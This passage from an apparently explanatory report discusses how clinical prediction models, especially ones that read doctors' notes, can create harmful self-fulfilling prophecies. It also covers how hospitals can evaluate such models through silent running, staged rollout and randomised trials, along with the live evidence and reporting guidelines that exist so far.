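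*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives formal results on this problem for a simple setting. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and treatment now depends on a model's prediction from one yes-or-no characteristic. In one example, doctors stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because these patients die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most no longer get it. Their survival gets worse, and the model separates the two groups better than before.

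They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment decisions. If the predicted probabilities still match the outcomes, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, so a change in AUROC can't by itself show whether a live model is helping. Real hospitals are more complicated than this setting, since treatment varies between patients and other things change at the same time.

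Predictions of death are especially hard to check when doctors withdraw life support because of them. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem in coma patients. If doctors predict a poor outcome and stop treatment, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the prediction was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that this hinders learning even when the patient would have died anyway, because the death still looks like independent confirmation.

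Models that use notes may have an additional feedback loop. If a doctor writes "high risk according to the model, discussed comfort care", the next prediction will use that sentence, and the predicted risk could rise without any change in the patient. Researchers can test for this by deleting mentions of the model and its consequences from later notes.

One remedy is to predict the outcome under a specified treatment, such as the risk of death with and without a ventilator. This requires data from randomised trials, or records that include every important reason doctors chose one treatment over another. Clinical notes may contain some of those reasons, but not necessarily all of them.

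### From silent running to a trial

A hospital can introduce a model in steps, with each one answering a question that the previous one leaves open.

1. **Test the final version on local records.** Use recent patients, report error rates by group, and recalibrate the probabilities if necessary.
2. **Run it silently.** The model makes predictions on live patients, but staff don't see them. This shows whether notes arrive in time and how many alerts there would be each day. Outcomes are still unaffected by the model, so it is the last chance to measure accuracy under normal care. Dutta and colleagues tested the updated Epic Sepsis Model in this way.
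3. **Show the predictions to one or two teams.** Record whether staff see each alert, what they do and how long it takes. Without this, nobody can tell a useless prediction from a useful one that staff ignored.
4. **Run a randomised trial.** Assign wards, hospitals or teams to work with or without the predictions, and compare deaths, complications or other outcomes that matter to patients. Randomising individual patients works less well, because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may treat the others differently too.
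5. **Keep monitoring.** Track treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy, and repeat the silent test after a major update.

Trials are rare partly because they need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each arm, and more if it randomises whole wards. Balcarcel and colleagues add that results can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Moffett and Weissman (2026), in *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, note that researchers have published hundreds of models for intensive care, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and rigorous trials have tested even fewer.

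There is little evidence from live use of models that use clinical notes. At Mount Sinai, staff found 519 cases of delirium in 3,031 assessed admissions with the model, compared with 184 in 3,992 in an earlier period. This suggests the model directs assessments to the right patients, but it doesn't show that patients benefited, because the two periods were four to five years apart and the later patients were sicker. Their median stay was 13.1 days, up from 6.8. Patients who received benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, got lower daily doses in the later period, but the share of patients who received them more than doubled.

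The University of Wisconsin's hospital tested a model that reads notes in real time to find patients who may be misusing opioids. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* compares 24 months of usual care with 6 months of automated screening. With this before-and-after design, any other change in the hospital's addiction care could affect the result.

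Two larger projects that attracted attention in 2026 don't appear to use free text at all. In Ontario, a randomised trial with about 15,000 patients at 13 hospitals is testing whether predictions can help prevent delirium. Its model uses ten routine items, such as age, illnesses and laboratory tests, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI-assisted trial to predict delirium launches* (2026). The study runs until the end of March 2027.

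The other project tested the Epic Deterioration Index, a general warning score, at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists the score's inputs as vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the raw improvement came from differences between the patients. The hospitals also trained staff and sent alerts directly to emergency teams, and the researchers credit the combination of the score, training and alerts.

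Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but weaker evidence than a trial. If the threshold is 60, a patient with a score of 59 is about as ill as one with 61, but only the second triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method to the Epic index on four wards. The method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and it works only if nothing else changes at the same score.

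| System | Does it read free text? | Live comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NYUTron, readmission | Yes | None; predictions on live discharges |
| Mount Sinai, delirium | Yes, with structured data | Before and after |
| Wisconsin, opioid misuse | Yes | Before and after |
| CONCERN, deterioration | Mainly uses patterns of documentation | Randomised trial |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | No | Before and after |
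| Ontario, delirium | No | Randomised trial, under way |

CONCERN is the nearest thing to a successful trial of a notes-based model, but its result can't be generalised to models that interpret the text of the notes. This report includes no randomised trial evidence for the three systems in the table that interpret text.

### Reporting guidelines and device rules

Three guidelines cover most papers in this field. TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper on a prediction model should report, including the patients, inputs, outcome, missing data and performance. TRIPOD-LLM adapts it to language models, for which readers also need to know the exact model version and the prompts. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a study's patients, inputs, outcome or analysis could have biased its results, and whether the results apply to their own patients. It is still needed alongside the two reporting checklists,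 because a paper can follow a checklist and describe a poor model. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI doesn't require authors to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect later performance. For software regulated as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles call for monitoring after release and let manufacturers describe planned updates in advance, so that not every update needs a new approval. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that this monitoring focuses mainly on predictive performance. In the example above, that focus would have favoured the policy under which 40 more patients died.
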